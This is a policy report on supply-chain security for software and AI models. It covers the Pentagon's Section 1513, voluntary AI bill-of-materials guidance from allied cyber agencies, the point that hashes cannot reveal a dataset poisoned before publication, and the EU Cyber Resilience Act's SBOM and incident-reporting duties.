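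Section 1513 covers systems that the Pentagon acquires. As worded, it would not cover a developer's most capable model if the developer kept it for its own research, even though that could be the model a foreign state most wants to steal.

The intelligence agencies' advice on AI supply chains is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded it in March with seven foreign partners, including the NSA. The guidance, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends isolated machines for testing outside data, model formats that cannot run code, and an AI bill of materials. In May, CISA and its G7 partners published minimum contents for such a list, which are not mandatory, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026).

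An AI bill of materials has the same limit as the xz entry above. It can list a dataset correctly without showing that someone has poisoned it. The Australian-led guidance warns that a hash confirms only that a dataset matches what the source published, so it can't reveal tampering before publication. Rebuilding a large model is rarely an option, because repeating the training could cost many millions of dollars and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights.

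The European Union has gone further than the United States in making its rules compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027 to products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to keep an SBOM in the technical documentation that regulators can request. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA recommends. An SSH server's SBOM could have met this minimum without listing xz. Fines for breaking the act's main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

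The act set an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for the duty to report attacks. Techzine's *When is an SBOM not an SBOM?* explains that a company must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, and give a detailed assessment two days later. 3CX ignored its customers' alerts for a week. A rule like this might have pushed it to investigate sooner, although the deadline starts only when the company learns of the attack.

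For an AI developer, the act covers apps that people install and the online services those apps need to work. It mostly doesn't cover a model that customers can use only through a website. The act regulates products on sale, so it does little to protect weights that a developer keeps on its own servers.
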